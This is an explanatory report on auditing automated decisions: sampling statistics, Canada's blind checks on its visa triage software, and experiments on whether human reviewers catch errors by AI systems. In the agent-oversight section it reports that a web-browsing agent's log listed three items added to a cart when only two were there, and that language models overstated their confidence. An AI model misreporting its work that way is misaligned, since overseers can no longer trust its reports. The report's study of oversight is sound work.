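If two reviewers do read the 400 files and each flags eight, with six files in common, they disagree on four files and agree on 396, or 99%. Kappa is (0.99 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.74. Raw agreement is similar for the careful pair (99%) and the idle pair (96%), but kappa distinguishes them.

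When errors are few, one file can change kappa a lot. If the careful pair had shared five flags instead of six, their kappa would have fallen to 0.62. Kappa also depends on what the lender compares, so a lender could publish a high figure for two reviewers who never opened a file. The idle reviewers' kappa is zero for their error flags. But a flag amounts to reversing the system's answer, so their flags also imply a decision to approve or refuse each applicant. The system approves 80% of applicants, and kappa for those implied decisions is about 0.88, because most of them match the system's decisions.

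It is safer to also publish how many files both reviewers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither did. None of these figures shows that the reviewers are right, because two people who misread the policy in the same way will have a kappa of 1.

### How Canada checks its visa triage

Canada has used blind review to check software that sorts visitor visa applications. Applicants must meet the visa's requirements (eligibility) and pass checks on matters such as crime and security (admissibility). The software can decide only eligibility, and only in the applicant's favour.

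Nalbandian describes the process used in a pilot that began in 2018 with online applications from China and India. Rules written by experienced officers first picked out files with signs of trouble, such as a criminal record, and sent them to an officer. A model sorted the rest into three tiers. In Tier 1, the simplest, the software found the applicant eligible, and an officer checked admissibility and made the final decision. Officers decided everything in Tiers 2 and 3. They had instructions not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 unless something came up during their own checks, so the software's finding on eligibility was final in most Tier 1 cases.

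To check the software's eligibility findings, IRCC took a random 10% of Tier 1 files each day and had officers decide eligibility and admissibility in full. The officers didn't know that the software had already found these applicants eligible. IRCC wanted the officers to agree with the software 99% of the time, and they met that target up to 19 February 2020.

That result is now old, because IRCC updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). IRCC's parliamentary briefing *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says only that "a certain percentage" of files go to full human review, and gives no results.

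#### How blind the officers are

Das and colleagues report that, according to IRCC, officers are not told the triage rules or the system's analysis of a file. IRCC states this in its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a risk questionnaire that Canadian federal bodies complete for automated decision systems. In the law thesis *Fair Process*, Tao (2025) doubts that this keeps officers from knowing how a file was triaged. Tier 1 files skip the eligibility review, so an officer who has to assess eligibility can work out that the file is in Tier 2 or 3.

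This probably does little damage to the daily check. IRCC sends the sampled Tier 1 files through Tier 2's manual review, where they look like any other Tier 2 file. An officer who guesses at the software's decision will guess that it did not approve the applicant, which should make the officer stricter and lower the agreement rate. The leak is more worrying for files that really are in Tiers 2 and 3, where the same guess could push an officer towards refusal.

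IRCC's other tools vary in how much officers see. Officers who handle work permits for people already in Canada get a spreadsheet showing the triage result, and IRCC relies on training and neutral presentation to stop it from swaying them. Reviewers from Global Affairs Canada, another federal department, warned that officers handling International Experience Canada permits might be less strict if they knew the software had approved eligibility. IRCC responds in its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* that staff will fully assess a random sample twice a week and that the user manual leaves out the triage rules. Leaving out the rules doesn't hide the result, so it does little to address the reviewers' concern.

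#### What 99% agreement can mean

The visa pilot's 99% is less impressive than it looks. Tao reports that IRCC set the Tier 1 threshold at a 99% approval rate. If officers approve nearly everyone of this type, an officer who approved every file unread would agree with the software every time. Kappa can't correct for this, because the software marked every file that IRCC checks as eligible. Chance agreement therefore equals actual agreement, and kappa is zero however carefully the officers work (or undefined, if they approve everyone). Seeding the sample with a few files that IRCC knows to be ineligible would better test whether officers are reading what they approve.

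The officers aren't a fully independent standard either. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that some of the rules come from machine learning on past files, which estimates how likely an officer is to approve a similar application. The daily check therefore compares today's officers with a summary of what earlier officers did. If both groups unfairly favour the same kind of applicant, the check will count that as agreement.

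#### What IRCC has published

IRCC released its impact assessment for the visa tool in January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal. The National Research Council, a federal body, had reviewed the tool in 2018, but IRCC did not publish the review until January 2025, as Tao notes. The reviewers called the methodology excellent. Nalbandian objects that the review was "effectively the Canadian government assessing itself".

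The review mainly covers how IRCC built the model, not how officers decide, so it is weak evidence about the daily check. IRCC attached the review to its public *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), which warns that the review doesn't cover everything in the federal directive on automated decisions, which came into effect later. In the assessment, IRCC reports that it has procedures for testing bias and logging overrides, but Das and colleagues found that it repeatedly marks such material as not publicly available.

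#### The dispute over refusals

Critics mainly worry about refusals, which the daily check doesn't cover. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. The records they can obtain don't clearly show whether automated triage was involved. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, argued that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file flagged as high-risk. She also cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. If the officers in the daily check work that fast, their decisions are a poor standard for judging the software.

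IRCC answered that officers assess every application fairly whatever the country of origin, and that its tools work under human oversight and, in New Canadian Media's paraphrase, "do not make or alter decisions". It added that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. The claim about decisions is too broad, because IRCC's website describes tools that approve eligibility and, for some types of application, processes that automate every approval, including the final decision. But according to the website, no tool refuses an application or recommends refusal. IRCC also teaches officers that the lack of an automatic approval doesn't mean they should refuse the application, according to its 2026 briefing.

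This answers the claim that software refuses people, but the lawyers object that an officer may treat the same file differently depending on its tier. IRCC could test that with the method it already uses for Tier 1. It could send a random share of Tier 3 files through the Tier 2 queue, where officers would not know their original tier, and compare their refusal rate with that of the files left in Tier 3.

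The department keeps its triage rules secret to prevent fraud. The concern is reasonable, because an applicant who knew what put a file in Tier 1 could tailor her application to fit. But the department could publish the number of files checked each year, the number on which officers disagreed with the software, and the refusal rate in each tier. These figures would help a fraudster very little, and they would let applicants' lawyers see how often officers overturn the software.

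## Choosing which decisions to review, and how many

A sample can only represent the list it comes from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. The lender's frame should contain all 100,000 decisions the system put into effect during the month, including the many that nobody will query.

### The list to draw from

Complaints and appeals make a poor sampling frame because few people use them. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers US health insurers that sell through the federal website HealthCare.gov. These insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed about 263,000 of the denials, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. The 34% they overturned is not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely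 to appeal.

Some automated decisions can't lead to a complaint. Banks use software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions look like money laundering, and the same software can close an alert before anyone reads it. Oracle's *Auto-Close* describes a feature that closes alerts based on criteria such as their age, status or score. A money launderer whose alert the software closed has no reason to object. The product keeps closed alerts for audit, so a bank can include them in the set it samples from. AUSTRAC's *Transaction monitoring*, guidance from Australia's financial-crime regulator, tells firms to review how they manage alerts and to audit any automated monitoring. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would help with both.

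Lawyers use a similar check on software that sorts a company's documents for a court case. The software sets aside documents it classes as irrelevant, which would otherwise go unread. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of these documents to estimate how many are relevant. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* reports that this test is joining or even replacing older ways of validating such software.

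The lender also has to check that its log is complete. If the system sent 600 refusals while a fault had stopped the logging, no sample drawn from the log can include them. Staff can find such a gap by comparing the number of log entries with the number of decision messages the system sent.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains how states sample unemployment benefit decisions for review. State agencies make these decisions with or without software, but the sampling problem is the same. Each state draws cases from a weekly batch and records how many payments and denials the batch contained, and the programme tests for incomplete lists. For the 2024 report, states drew 8,124 denials based on a worker's past earnings and removed 237 because the case didn't belong in the population or the claimant had withdrawn. A lender should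 likewise list every file it removes and give the reason, since staff could otherwise drop awkward cases unnoticed.

The programme's data on paid claims go back to January 1988, but it began investigating denials only in August 2001. Until then, its samples could not include workers whose claims a state had wrongly denied.

### A draw that nobody can steer

Suppose reviewers check 400 of a lender's 100,000 decisions and find eight errors. The other 99,600 decisions could in principle all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.008% to 99.6%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for people who check a language model's answers. The lender can narrow the range for its own error rate only because the 400 files were drawn at random. If 10% of all decisions were wrong, a random 400 would contain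 about 40 errors and almost never as few as eight.

People are bad at choosing randomly by hand, and may favour short files without noticing. Taking every 250th entry is better, but it can skew the sample if the log has a pattern, for instance if a nightly batch always starts with the same broker's applications.

The lender can draw a sound sample in a few minutes. At the end of the month, it freezes the log and numbers the entries from 1 to 100,000. Someone outside the lending team, such as an internal auditor, then picks a seed, the starting number for a program that selects 400 files at random. The lender saves the frozen list, the seed and the program so that an inspector can repeat the draw and get the same files. The auditor should pick the seed only once, after the freeze. Otherwise an analyst could reorder the list to keep a bad case out, or try several seeds and keep the draw that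 makes the lender look best.

The people whose work is being reviewed shouldn't know in advance which decisions the review will cover. If the lender always reviewed decisions from the first Monday of the month, its engineers could postpone a risky update until the Tuesday.

Under a model agreement from the U.S. Department of Justice, the regulator chooses which samples to review. The agreement is for companies that use software to find documents that antitrust investigators have requested. The company draws five random samples from the documents the software classed as irrelevant. The Department picks one or two and reads them, usually in less than a day. The company can't give one sample special treatment, because it doesn't know which the Department will pick. A financial supervisor could likewise ask the lender for five random samples of 400 and choose which to review.

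The lender must then review every file it drew, including any that are hard to find. Reporting a missing file is safer than replacing it with the next one on the list, because the missing files may be the ones where something went wrong. If ten of the 400 files are missing and the other 390 contain eight errors, the sample's error rate is between 2% (8 in 400) and 4.5% (18 in 400). The U.S. Department of Labor publishes its completion rates, which were about 98% for both payments and denials in the 2024 report.

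### What 400 files can show

Assume for now that reviewers are always right. (Correcting the results for their mistakes takes a further calculation.)

With eight errors in 400 decisions, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. If the true rate were at the upper end, a sample of 400 would contain eight or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, eight or more would be equally rare. If the lender drew a new sample every month and calculated the interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would include the true rate for their month.

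The lender can therefore tell a regulator that the system probably made between 900 and 3,900 errors that month. If the lender had set a maximum error rate of 3%, this sample would not prove that the system had stayed within that limit, because the interval extends past 3%.

A sample with no errors doesn't show that the system makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

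n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if reviewers find no errors in 300 files, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet had a particular adverse event, provided they had treated more than 30 patients.

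The rule gives a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of missing a higher error rate. Teaching notes from the University of York use the stricter two-sided convention, which allows 2.5% and gives a limit of about 1.2% for 300 clean files. A lender should state which convention it used. Under either one, proving a very low error rate takes a lot of reviewing. To show that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 files and find no errors, which would take 1,000 hours at twenty minutes per file.

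### How many files to review

The usual formula for planning a sample is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the error rate the lender expects, E is the margin it will accept on either side, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If the lender expects 2% and wants a margin of one percentage point, it needs 753 files, or 251 hours of review. For a margin of half a point it needs 3,012 files and about 1,000 hours. Halving the margin always quadruples the work.

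The formula is only for planning. It assumes that the interval extends equally far on both sides of the observed error rate, which is a poor approximation when a sample contains only a few errors. For eight errors in 400 it gives 0.6% to 3.4%, and a lender that reported this interval would understate the upper limit by half a percentage point.

The number of decisions the system made doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only when the sample is a large share of the total, and the margin then shrinks by a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the total. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) includes this adjustment for a sample of 1,000 from 19,405 research papers, checked by a reviewer who couldn't see the software's labels. The adjustment reduces the largest possible margin only from 3.1 points to 3.0. For 400 decisions out of 100,000, it makes almost no difference.

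A fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule, although it is a common one (Canada's check of its visa software took 10% of the simplest files). Here is what a 1% rule would mean for three lenders whose systems all get 2% of decisions wrong:

| Decisions a month | Files reviewed | Hours | Errors the sample should contain | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 7 | 0.4 | Very little. Two months in three, it finds no errors |
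| 100,000 | 1,000 | 333 | 20 | The error rate, to within about 0.9 points |
| 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 16,667 | 1,000 | The error rate, to within about 0.1 points |

The smallest lender could report "no errors found" most months, even though finding no errors in 20 files is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. The largest would pay about a hundred full-time reviewers for precision it hardly needs.

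The unemployment programme sets sample sizes as numbers instead of percentages. The ten smallest states sample 360 paid claims a year and all others sample 480, which the U.S. Department of Labor confirmed in a recent letter. Every state also samples 150 of each of three types of denial. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the workers' rights group NELP, reports that in 2023 Georgia's reviewers examined 146 of about 14,000 denials based on past earnings, and California's examined 134 of about 157,000. California had eleven times as many denials, but its estimate is about as precise as Georgia's.

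### Sampling refusals and approvals separately

If a lender refuses about 20% of applications, a simple random sample of 800 decisions would include only about 160 refusals. A lender that worries about wrong refusals can stratify the sample by drawing 400 approvals and 400 refusals.

| Stratum | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Decisions each file stands for | Estimated errors |
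|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20,000 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Approvals | 80,000 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | 200 | 1,000 |

Refusals make up a fifth of all decisions, so the overall error rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 2.0%. Ignoring the strata and dividing 25 errors by 800 files gives 3.1%, which is too high because refusals are half of the sample but only a fifth of the decisions. If a lender over-sampled approvals instead, the same mistake could understate its error rate.

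With the equal split, the error rate for refusals has a margin of about 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 points if the sample had contained only 160 refusals. The margin for the overall error rate is about one point, the same as for a simple random sample of 800. The lender could minimize that overall margin by sampling each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), a rule called Neyman allocation. The sample would then contain about 263 refusals and 537 approvals, but the margin would fall only slightly, to 0.9 points.

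With more strata, dividing the sample equally among them can make the estimate much less accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions by the OpenAI model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. When they divided the 200 equally among the groups, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically wrong by 4.6 percentage points. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.5 points, and the best possible allocation barely improved on that. A simple random sample of 200 would have been wrong by about 2.8 points. The equal split was worse than not grouping at all because it assigned too many reviews to groups with few answers.

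The lender should set the split before it sees the month's results. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes a similar audit for AI benchmarks, says that any allocation based on how much results vary must be based on pilot data, not the final audit. Last month's review could serve as the pilot.

#### When every file has its own chance of selection

The last two columns of the table use inverse-probability weights. Each refusal had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each one that the reviewers find wrong stands for 50 wrong refusals, and 20 stand for 1,000. The same method works when files have different chances of selection, for example if the lender makes a £20,000 loan four times as likely to be drawn as a £5,000 one. The lender only needs to record each file's chance and count each wrong decision as 1 divided by that chance.

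Sometimes the chances of selection differ unintentionally. The unemployment programme samples weekly payments, so a worker who receives benefits for twenty weeks is about twenty times as likely to appear as one who receives them for a single week. The U.S. Department of Labor warns that estimates of claimants' characteristics can be biased unless analysts weight for this. The problem is milder for the lender, where someone who applies three times in a month has three chances of selection. The lender can estimate the share of decisions that are wrong without correcting for this, but it needs to correct for it to estimate the share of applicants it has wronged.

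Very small chances of selection can make the estimated error rate unstable. If the lender gives some approvals a 1 in 5,000 chance and one of those reviewed is wrong, that single file adds 5,000 errors to the estimate, or five percentage points if there are 100,000 decisions. It is better to set a minimum chance for every decision. Weighting cannot correct for leaving out decisions that had no chance of selection.

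### Small groups and shared causes

Figures for small groups are often much less certain than they look. O'Rourke's brief breaks down California's 134 reviewed denials by whether the state had recalculated the worker's earnings, and over which period. In one group of only 12 cases, 81% of denials were improper. If about ten of the 12 were improper, the exact 95% interval runs from 52% to 98%. The equivalent figure for Georgia, 34%, comes from two cases.

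A lender that breaks 400 refusals down by age, region and type of work will have groups too small to give precise error rates. To measure a 5% error rate among self-employed applicants to within two percentage points, it would need about 456 of their files. It can sample these applicants as a separate stratum or combine several months of files, though a combined figure can hide a recent change. If it compares twenty groups, it should expect about one to look unusual at the 95% level by chance.

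Errors can also share a cause. According to O'Rourke, wrong figures for past wages accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's earnings-based denials, though not every such error made the denial improper. The software fault that missed the plumber's second account could also cause many errors. If it affected 300 refusals in a month, a simple random sample of 400 decisions would have a 70% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 400 drawn only from refusals would be almost certain to. If it affected only 50 refusals, the chances would be 18% and 64%.

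Clusters do more harm if the lender reviews files in blocks. It may be convenient to pick four days and review 100 files from each, but if a data feed failed on one of those days, many of that day's files will be wrong together. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of files in each block, and ρ measures how much more alike two decisions from the same day are than two decisions from different days. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 400 files contain about as much information as 67 files drawn from the whole month.

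A random draw from the full log avoids this problem, and its interval is valid for that month even if all the errors have one cause. The sample is a much weaker guide to the next month, when the feed might fail for a week or not at all. Reviewers need separate rules for judging whether a change from one month to the next is real.

### Looking where errors are likely

The lender could instead pick 400 refusals in which the software's income figure is far below what the applicant stated. If 60 of those refusals are wrong, reviewers find an error about every two hours, compared with one every 17 hours in a simple random sample.

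The 15% error rate applies only to refusals of that kind, and no weighting can turn it into a rate for the whole system.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured this trade-off with data from the IRS, the US tax authority. The researchers used tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had selected at random and audited in detail, so they knew what an audit of each return would find. Each method tested could pick 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000. Over the whole period, random selection found $12.7 million in unpaid tax, while picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million.

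The targeted audits poorly represented taxpayers in general. When the researchers used a model trained on those audits to estimate the average underpayment, its estimates were off by 16.4% on average. They also varied less between simulations than estimates from random audits, so an analyst who judged the estimates by their consistency would have trusted the wrong ones.

#### Sending people the uncertain cases

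A popular way to target reviews is to select the decisions with the lowest model confidence. This works only as well as the model's confidence predicts its errors, and it misses mistakes made with high confidence, such as the plumber's refusal.

Confidence scores from language models can be far too high. Choi and colleagues asked eight models to answer 1,000 questions that included images and to state how likely each answer was to be correct. All eight were overconfident on average, by between 10 and almost 60 points. More confident answers were usually more accurate, so the scores still helped sort answers into groups for random sampling. A lender's credit-scoring model may be better calibrated, but the lender has to check that by reviewing some of the confident decisions too.

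A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more useful confidence scores. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. This worked better than passing on random decisions only when the fast model's confidence was informative. For two of the fast models it worked no better than random selection, even though they were the most accurate of those not specially trained for the task. The second opinion came from a model, but the same problem would affect human reviewers who receive only the uncertain cases.

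#### The public-services experiment

*Beyond accuracy* tested how much such a rule depends on technical details. In April 2026 its author had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions MPs had asked the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics under each of eight configurations. These differed in, for example, whether the instructions included examples or told the model to reason before answering. The author then compared the model's answers with topic labels from human coders.

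The rule flagged an answer for human review if a probability extracted from the model's output was below 0.99. Accuracy was similar under all eight configurations, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

| Configuration | Accuracy of all answers | Answers flagged | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 69.6% | 36.0% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.5% | 0.9% | 68.7% |

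The rule was useful with the default configuration. It flagged about 430 answers, including roughly 240 of the 365 that differed from the human labels. The other 125 or so would have gone unread. With step-by-step reasoning, the same rule flagged only about 11 answers and let through around 370 that differed from the human labels.

The second result calls for caution because, when the model reasons first, the procedure may extract the probability from a point before the final answer. The number may therefore not express confidence in that answer, and a better extraction method might have narrowed the gap. But a firm could make the same mistake in live use, and its reviewers would notice only that they had less to do. No reviewers took part in the experiment, so it measures which answers would reach them but not what they would do.

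Another common approach is to run several versions of a model and review the cases on which they disagree. *Beyond accuracy* gives a reason to doubt this too. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same answer, and it differed from the human label. A reviewer who read only the disputed cases would miss all of these. Excluding the disputed cases is also misleading, because it raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any of its answers.

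### Dividing a fixed budget

A lender that can afford 267 hours of review a month, or 800 files, should split them between a random part and a targeted part. One workable division is:

| Part | Files | How the lender picks them | Errors it should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusals | 250 | Each refusal has a 1 in 80 chance | 12 or 13 |
| Random approvals | 250 | Each approval has a 1 in 320 chance | 3 |
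| Targeted | 300 | Low confidence, known weak points, unusual cases | 45, if 15% are wrong |

Reviewers should find about 60 errors across the three parts, compared with 25 if the lender drew all 800 files at random in two equal strata. The estimated error rate would be slightly less precise, with a margin of 1.2 points instead of 1.0. If the lender has just installed the system, or has little idea where the system goes wrong, it should make the random part larger.

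The random part of the sample shouldn't be too small. In the tax study, replacing a tenth of the targeted audits with random ones cut the bias in the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1% and cost little revenue. But estimates from those few random audits alone varied about two and a half times as much as estimates from 600 random audits. The study estimated sums of money, which vary far more than a count of errors, so a lender's estimates would be steadier. Henderson and colleagues did better by giving riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weighting each result to account for that chance. With one version of this method, the audits found $40.5 million and the estimate had almost no bias, though it still varied more than estimates from purely random audits.

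A lender with a statistician could do the same with its 800 files. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that picks some files at random and targets the rest at the groups where results are hardest to predict, and it too weights each result by its chance of selection. The auditor keeps drawing files until the interval is narrow enough, using a type that remains valid however often the auditor looks at it. A lender that uses ordinary intervals must fix the number of files in advance, because if it stops as soon as the error rate looks good, the reported rate will be too low.

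Most lenders will find it simpler to keep the random and targeted parts separate. They should calculate the error rate from the random part only, and report the targeted part as a list of errors and their causes. A file that appears in both parts needs only one review, and the result counts in both.

The random part can also show how common a newly discovered fault is. Suppose reviewers find dozens of refusals in the targeted part in which the software missed a second account, and four of the 250 random refusals have the same fault. Each of the four represents 80 refusals, so the fault affected about 320 that month, with a 95% interval from roughly 90 to 800. A fault that common justifies searching the log for the other cases.

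## Whether human reviewers catch the errors in front of them

If a lender's system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a random sample of 400 files will contain about eight errors, but the lender learns only about the ones its reviewers notice. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of wrong decisions he marks as wrong, and his false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions he marks as wrong. Reviewers who raised no false alarms but caught only 60% of errors would find about five of the eight, and the lender would report an error rate of about 1.2%.

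Most of the evidence on how often reviewers catch errors comes from experiments in which people check answers they believe an AI produced. The results vary a great deal with the kind of error. Participants caught 92% of the errors in one case and only 31% in another.

### Checking figures against a table

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared all the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

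The researchers varied three things at random and measured how people did on the last seven tables.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of disagreeing | Participants who rejected a figure had to type the correct one, or only had to reject it | With typing, they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms |
| First impression | The first three figures were all correct, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
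| Pay | The most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus, or there was no bonus | No meaningful effect |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort. The people who had to type did correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

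A lender can easily create the same problem by asking reviewers for a written explanation only when they disagree with the system. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them. A lender could also ask for written reasons on every file, so that agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers didn't assign people their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

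Detection depended even more on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen.

These results don't show how much harm the AI's suggestions did, because no group worked without them and some participants might have misread the definitions anyway. Errors were also very common. Four of the last seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%.

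### Mistakes with an AI's name on them

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people treat the same mistake differently when they think an AI made it. They had 1,339 Greek teachers each review one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. In some exercises four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. In the others only one was right and the fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague and told the rest that it came from an AI.

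When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

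The teachers left much of the error uncorrected under either label. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it finished 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one. Some teachers may have thought that a wrong answer deserved partial credit, and no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from seeing the suggested 5.

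Goulas and colleagues offer the explanation that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent, but their evidence is weak. The teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own marks, and the results are hard to reconcile. The article reports that teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague in both cases, yet its statistical analysis attributes most of the effect in the harsh case to the AI seeming more able.

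In lending, a refusal is the harsh decision. If underwriters behave like these teachers, they will let more wrong refusals stand because software made them, and the lender will underestimate its error rate for refusals. The experiment can't show whether they do, since each teacher judged one invented case with nothing at stake for a real student. One of its authors told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

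### When more explanation makes reviewers worse

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) found in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, that showing reviewers how a system reached its answer can hinder them. They asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit decisions while imagining that they were the applicant. Two decisions were correct and three were wrong refusals. Participants knew that the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for each correct answer.

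The first group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. The second saw only the factors it used and how much each counted. The third saw those factors with some background data, and the fourth saw the same plus the exact decision rule. The table leaves out the second group, whose results were similar to the third's or somewhat better on the hardest error.

| Reason the refusal was wrong | Caught with a list of all data | Caught with factors and background | Caught with the exact rule added |
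|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm used a debt collection that the applicant never had | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| It looked only at debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000 | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| It failed to consider an income of £280,000 | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The explanations helped slightly when participants could compare the algorithm's data with the applicant's profile, but did considerable harm when the algorithm used correct data badly. Even so, 76% to 78% of people who got the fuller explanations said they were confident they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who got only the list.

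Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. They did not test this, but if they are right, it would be a serious problem in sighted review. The plumber's reviewer, for example, could confirm that the software applied the minimum income correctly and never look for a second account.

The participants were members of the public, so trained underwriters might do better. The second and third refusals are also less clearly wrong, because the researchers judged them by their own predictions of who would miss a payment.

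#### A better display for checking agents

People who check the work of AI agents often have to read a long record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this kind of checking with an agent that browses the web, each with 12 participants from a large technology company. In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it carried out several tasks. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two of them.

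The researchers tried out three designs in the second study and used the results to build a new display. It lists the assumptions the agent made and the requirements of the task, with a green tick beside each requirement that the agent recorded as met. In the third study, each participant judged four finished answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

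With the new display, participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, down from 271. Their accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the old display, but this difference of two judgements out of 48 is far too small to show a real improvement.

The paper's averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one only reduced false alarms, by two. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The ticks may have contributed, because the new display also showed a tick when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

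### Professionals who overrule the system too readily

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and said whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

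About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same extent. Those who decided alone tended to prefer women and Germans. With the generic AI, the preference for women turned into a preference for men. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

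Still, neither AI had much influence. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good, and say they did not observe automation bias. The study did not measure how often people detect errors, because the participants chose between two applicants and had no finished decision to check.

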